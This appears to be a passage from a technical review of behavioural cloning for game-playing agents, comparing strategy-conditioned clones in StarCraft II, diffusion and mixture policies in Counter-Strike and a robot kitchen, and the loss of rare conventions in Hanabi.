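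The researchers described each match by how much of the Terran player's army each of 15 unit types made up. They reduced these 15 numbers to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. Each match became a point on a map, where nearby points represent similar armies. During training, the clone received the match's coordinates along with each observation. When the clone played, the researchers chose a point and kept it for the whole game.

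A clustering program found 62 groups of matches on the map. Justesen and colleagues picked four groups with very different armies and used the centre of each as a setting for the clone. They also trained a separate clone on each group's matches alone. Every version played 100 games against the built-in Easy opponent.

| Army | Matches in the group | Wins, separate clone | Wins, shared clone with this setting |
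|---|---|---|---|
| Hellions and Cyclones (vehicles) | 189 | 3 | 27 |
| Marines (basic infantry) only | 74 | 7 | 76 |
| Marines and Siege Tanks | 149 | 18 | 47 |
| Fewer Marines, more Widow Mines | 97 | 0 | 16 |

A pooled clone without the coordinates won 41 games. The shared clone beat the separate clones at every setting, which fits the researchers' explanation that the separate clones had too little data to handle unfamiliar situations.

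The average over the four settings is 41.5 wins, almost the same as the plain clone's 41. This may be a coincidence, since four hand-picked settings are not a fair sample of the data, but it suggests that the description did not make the clone stronger overall. It mainly let the researchers choose a strategy that worked well.

Picking the best of four settings after the fact usually exaggerates its advantage, but a second test confirmed this one. Before each game, a program chose the setting $j$ with the highest value of

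$$\bar{X}_j + C\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{X}_j$ is the setting's share of wins so far, $n_j$ is the number of games played with it, $t$ is the total number of games and $C$ is a constant. The square root favours settings with few games, so the program keeps trying all of them. It chose the Marine setting in 59 of 100 games and won 47 of those, or 80%. It won 61 games in total because it spent the other 41 on weaker settings.

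The Marine strategy may have succeeded partly because of how it was tested. The researchers report that the scripted program controlling the army had several flaws, and an all-out attack with one type of unit is probably easier for it to manage than an army of tanks and infantry. A different setting might work better with another scripted program or against a stronger opponent.

The clone given the coordinates predicted 48.17% of the players' choices correctly, barely more than the plain clone's 48.09%. The coordinates probably added little because both clones could see the player's existing units and buildings, which make the strategy obvious once the player has built, for example, ten tanks.

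The shared clone also followed some settings loosely. With the Widow Mine setting, its average army was 0.36 from the chosen point on the map and 0.42 from the centre of the vehicle group, so it was nearly as close to the wrong group as to the right one. The separate clone trained on Widow Mine matches was weaker but matched the style more closely, with an average army only 0.04 from its group's centre.

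The description also depends on the whole match, including what happened after each decision. A player who planned to build tanks but lost before making any may look like one who wanted only Marines. One of the 62 groups contains matches where the Terran player built no army. Most of those players probably lost or quit early, so a clone set to match that group would be imitating an early end to the game rather than a plan.

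### Build orders from human replays

AlphaStar uses a more detailed description of strategy. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a policy that receives a summary, called $z$, of a strategy sampled from human games. Han and colleagues used the same input in TStarBot-X. They list its contents as a build order of 20 entries (the sequence in which the player built things), the location of each entry, and a record of the units that appeared in the match. To choose a strategy, the researchers pick a human replay and give the program its summary.

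A build order describes the opening, when a player's plan is hardest to infer from the game itself. It also depends less than the whole army's composition on how the match ended. But there are far too many build orders to try each one, whereas Justesen and colleagues' program found a good point on a two-dimensional map within 100 games.

Han and colleagues' fine-tuned clone won 90% of its games against the Elite built-in opponent whether they left the summary blank or drew it from a set of 174 human summaries. The choice of strategy made no visible difference to the average result, much as in Justesen and colleagues' test. However, a built-in opponent probably doesn't learn to expect a strategy it has seen before, so we can't infer much from this result about the value of variety against people.

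The summary is also used when reinforcement learning follows cloning. As in AlphaStar, Han and colleagues sometimes rewarded the program for staying close to the human build order. But when they reproduced AlphaStar's training with far less computing power, the main program still settled on one of two early attacks within a few days.

### Six clones from six sets of replays

To get more variety, Han and colleagues fine-tuned their finished clone separately on six subsets of replays, which could overlap. Each subset covers one strategy or unit that human players often use:

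- Hydralisks
- Lurkers
- Mutalisks, which fly
- the Nydus Network, which moves an army through tunnels
- Tunneling Claws, an upgrade for burrowed units
- the worker rush, an attack with workers

Each of the six clones started with the general clone's skills. This should avoid the main weakness of Justesen and colleagues' separate clones, which had to learn the whole task from between 74 and 189 matches. But the researchers have to store a network for every strategy and choose the strategies in advance, so any style they overlook gets no clone.

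The six clones became starting points for opponents that searched for weaknesses in the main program during reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues report that this made the strategies more varied, but they also introduced other new kinds of opponents, so the six subsets may account for only part of the improvement.

### Representing several actions without a label

Unlike these methods, a mixture policy needs no information about the player or the match. It can represent several separate actions for the same screen, so when half the players go left around the rock and half go right, it doesn't have to steer into the rock.

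The simplest way to keep play styles apart is to divide each control into ranges, or bins, and have the clone predict a probability for each one. If half the players turn 30° left and half turn 30° right, each of those bins gets a probability of one half. Pearce and colleagues point out that each bin produces a single value, which limits how precisely the clone can aim, and that using separate bins for horizontal and vertical mouse movement brings back the problem of independent heads.

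Clustering whole actions, as the MineRL teams did, keeps the parts of an action together but limits which actions the clone can choose. A refinement called K-means+Residual adds a learned correction to the centre of the chosen cluster. This improves precision, but the clone still averages different actions that fall into the same cluster.

Changing the penalty without changing the form of the output is less effective. Spick and colleagues trained their Doom clones' mouse movements with squared error but tripled the penalty for turning the wrong way, and found the resulting movement much more human-like. However, the tripled penalty does not keep two options apart. In the rock example with 70% of the frames going right, it moves the best angle from 12° to almost 0°, straight at the rock.

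A Gaussian mixture predicts several bell curves instead of one:

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k(s)\, \mathcal{N}\big(a;\, \mu_k(s),\, \sigma_k(s)^2\big)$$

Each curve has its own centre $\mu_k$, width $\sigma_k$ and probability $\alpha_k$. The clone picks one curve according to these probabilities and then draws an action from it. At the rock, with two curves centred on 30° left and 30° right, each with a standard deviation of 5°, about 0.1% of the angles would fall within 15° of straight ahead, compared with 38% for a single curve. The researchers have to choose the number of curves, $K$, in advance. With too few, one curve covers several options and averages them again.

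### How diffusion arrives at one action

A diffusion model has no fixed number of options. It starts with random numbers and turns them into an action in small steps. Many image generators use the same technique.

In training, the program takes a recorded action $a$ and mixes it with random noise $z$ (unrelated to AlphaStar's summary):

$$a_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\, a + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_\tau}\, z$$

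The number $\bar\alpha_\tau$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. The network receives the screen, the noisy action and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise. In play, it starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise it predicts until a clean action is left. Pearce and colleagues used 20 such steps in Counter-Strike.

The training penalty is a squared error, which might be expected to cause averaging. It doesn't, because the noisy action itself becomes a clue. Suppose again that half the players steer 30° left and half 30° right. If we count angles in units of 30°, with right as positive, the best estimate of the original angle is

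$$30^\circ \times \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\; a_\tau}{1 - \bar\alpha_\tau}\right)$$

If the noisy action is 0.5, slightly to the right, the best estimate of the original turn depends on the amount of noise. With heavy noise ($\bar\alpha_\tau = 0.01$), the value gives almost no information about the original, so the best estimate is 1.5°, close to the average of the two turns. At $\bar\alpha_\tau = 0.5$ it is 18°. With little noise ($\bar\alpha_\tau = 0.9$) it is 30°, because a left turn would hardly ever produce this value. Early steps therefore begin near the average, and later steps move towards one of the two real options, with chance determining which.

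The network removes noise from all parts of the action together, and the parts influence each other at every step, so they can stay consistent. If one player turns without jumping and another jumps without turning, the result should match one of the two players.

Pearce and colleagues also tested two ways to avoid the occasional bad action. Diffusion-X repeats the last denoising step several times, which moves the action towards more common ones. Diffusion-KDE generates several candidate actions and picks the one in the region where candidates are most concentrated. In the claw-machine example, both methods removed stray actions and kept the two main options, but reduced the variety within each. The effect resembles applying a low sampling temperature to each option separately.

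Guidance, a common technique from image generation, worsened results in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm had learned from human demonstrations. It strengthens the influence of the input, here the current observation, on the output. Strong guidance cut the share of attempts with four completed tasks from 63% to 8%. It also made the robot start with the bottom burner in 25% of attempts, compared with 10% for people. Guidance favours actions that are distinctive of a particular situation, so in pooled game data it might also favour a few players' unusual habits.

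The kitchen results also suggest that mode averaging is not always the biggest problem. With the best network design, a clone trained with squared error completed four tasks in 69% of attempts, compared with 34% for a clone with separate bins and 88% for Diffusion-X. Uncoordinated movements seem to have done more harm there than averaged ones.

### The Counter-Strike test

Pearce and colleagues tested the same methods in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. The player stands on a platform in the middle of a map and shoots enemies who rush in from all sides. The clone sees the screen and controls the mouse and the trigger. Several enemies may be in view, so the player often has more than one sensible place to aim.

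The table gives the average score over three 10-minute sessions and the distance between the clone's actions and the player's. The distance measures how much the clone's actions would have to shift to match the player's overall pattern, so a lower number means a closer match. It is given for single actions and for sequences of one and two seconds. The researchers processed the image with either a small network trained from scratch or ResNet18, which had already been trained to recognise objects in photographs.

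| Image network | Method | Score | Distance, single action | Distance, 1 second | Distance, 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Squared error | 6.9 | 19.0 | 37.6 | 54.7 |
| Small | Separate bins | 7.8 | 12.9 | 35.0 | 55.9 |
| Small | Diffusion | 12.9 | 14.3 | 34.5 | 52.8 |
| Small | Diffusion-X | 17.3 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 47.8 |
| ResNet18 | Squared error | 17.8 | 5.5 | 28.1 | 48.9 |
| ResNet18 | Separate bins | 14.7 | 6.6 | 31.3 | 53.0 |
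| ResNet18 | K-means+Residual | 16.8 | 3.8 | 29.2 | 51.8 |
| ResNet18 | Energy-based model | 4.3 | 17.2 | 50.0 | 74.1 |
| ResNet18 | Diffusion | 19.0 | 6.3 | 29.5 | 50.4 |
| ResNet18 | Diffusion-X | 24.0 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 44.4 |
| | Human player | 36.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The energy-based model, which learns to rate possible actions and then searches for one with a good rating, did worst. Diffusion-X had the highest score with both image networks and came closest to the player over one and two seconds, although K-means+Residual was slightly closer for single actions.

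Much of the gain came from making unusual actions rarer and from better image processing, rather than from keeping different options apart. With ResNet18, ordinary diffusion scored only 1.2 points more than squared error, which could be chance because each had only three sessions. The extra cleaning steps in Diffusion-X added another 5 points by making unusual actions rarer. With the small network, ordinary diffusion had a clearer advantage of 6 points. Better image processing mattered at least as much, and alone raised the squared-error clone from 6.9 to 17.8.

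Diffusion is also slower. Diffusion-X made 18 decisions a second, compared with 200 for the clone trained with squared error, because it has to run part of the network once for each denoising step. The game runs in real time and the recordings contain 16 actions a second, so 18 is barely enough. Diffusion-X still scored higher than the squared-error clone.

All 45,000 frames of training data, about 47 minutes of play, came from one highly skilled player. The test therefore shows how well these methods handle variation within a single player, such as sometimes aiming at the left enemy and sometimes at the right, but not whether they can keep several players' styles apart.

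Data pooled from many players is likely to be harder for diffusion models, because Pearce and colleagues' method does not address how one step connects to the next, as they acknowledge. The view soon shows which enemy the clone is aiming at, but a preference for hiding or attacking may take much longer to appear. All their clones were still far from the player's behaviour over two seconds. A clone could use a strategy description to keep its plan steady and a diffusion model to choose each movement.

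### Rare conventions in Hanabi

A pooled clone may also fail to learn a play style because that style is rare in the data. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player sees their partner's cards but not their own, and the two exchange a limited number of hints about colour and rank. The team loses a life if a player plays a card at the wrong time.

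Experienced players use conventions that give a hint more meaning than the rules do. In the finesse, for example, a player gives a hint about one card to get their partner to play a different card. To detect conventions, Fukushima and Puphal calculate how likely a play is to fail if the player knows only the hints' literal meaning, then subtract the actual failure rate. In one finesse situation, the calculated failure rate is 69.6% but the actual rate is 5.7%, a gap of 63.9 percentage points.

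The researchers trained a clone on 1,700 games from an online community that teaches a shared set of conventions. When the clone played with a copy of itself, every game ended with a score of zero, so they measured its conventions while it played with a program trained by reinforcement learning.

The clone kept the most common convention, which is to play a card immediately after a colour hint about it. For a newly drawn card, its gap was 59.9 points, compared with about 52 for human players. In rarer situations the gap disappeared or became negative. A negative gap means that plays failed more often than literal information predicts. The table compares the clone with people from the collection that supplied its training games.

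| Situation | Share of human plays | Gap, people | Gap, clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hint about a different card | 1.1% | 48.9 | -5.7 |
| Rank hint about a different card | 0.8% | 39.9 | -8.1 |
| Newest card, no hint about it | 1.1% | 37.2 | -32.0 |
| Older card, no hint about it | 0.7% | 35.3 | -17.6 |

Fukushima and Puphal attribute the loss to rarity. They trained a second clone on the same amount of play by the partner program. This clone kept most of the program's conventions, but in one rare situation, playing the newest card without a hint, its gap fell from 23.5 points to 2.6. A clone can therefore lose a rare habit even if all its demonstrations come from one program. When trained on 20,000 games instead of about 1,900, the program's clone matched the program more closely overall, so more human games might also preserve more human conventions.

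Pooling could make this problem worse, because a convention that only one player in twenty uses is twenty times rarer in the pooled data than it would be if everyone used it. The Hanabi study doesn't test this, because it has no clones of single players and its players come from a community that teaches everyone the same conventions.

The choice of partner also weakens the evidence that the clone lost the finesse convention. The program it was paired with almost never uses hints about one card to prompt the play of another. Even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would read such a message into hints the program gave for other reasons, and play the wrong card. A skilled human player might make the same mistake with this partner. The researchers would have to pair the clone with someone who uses the convention to find out whether it had lost it.
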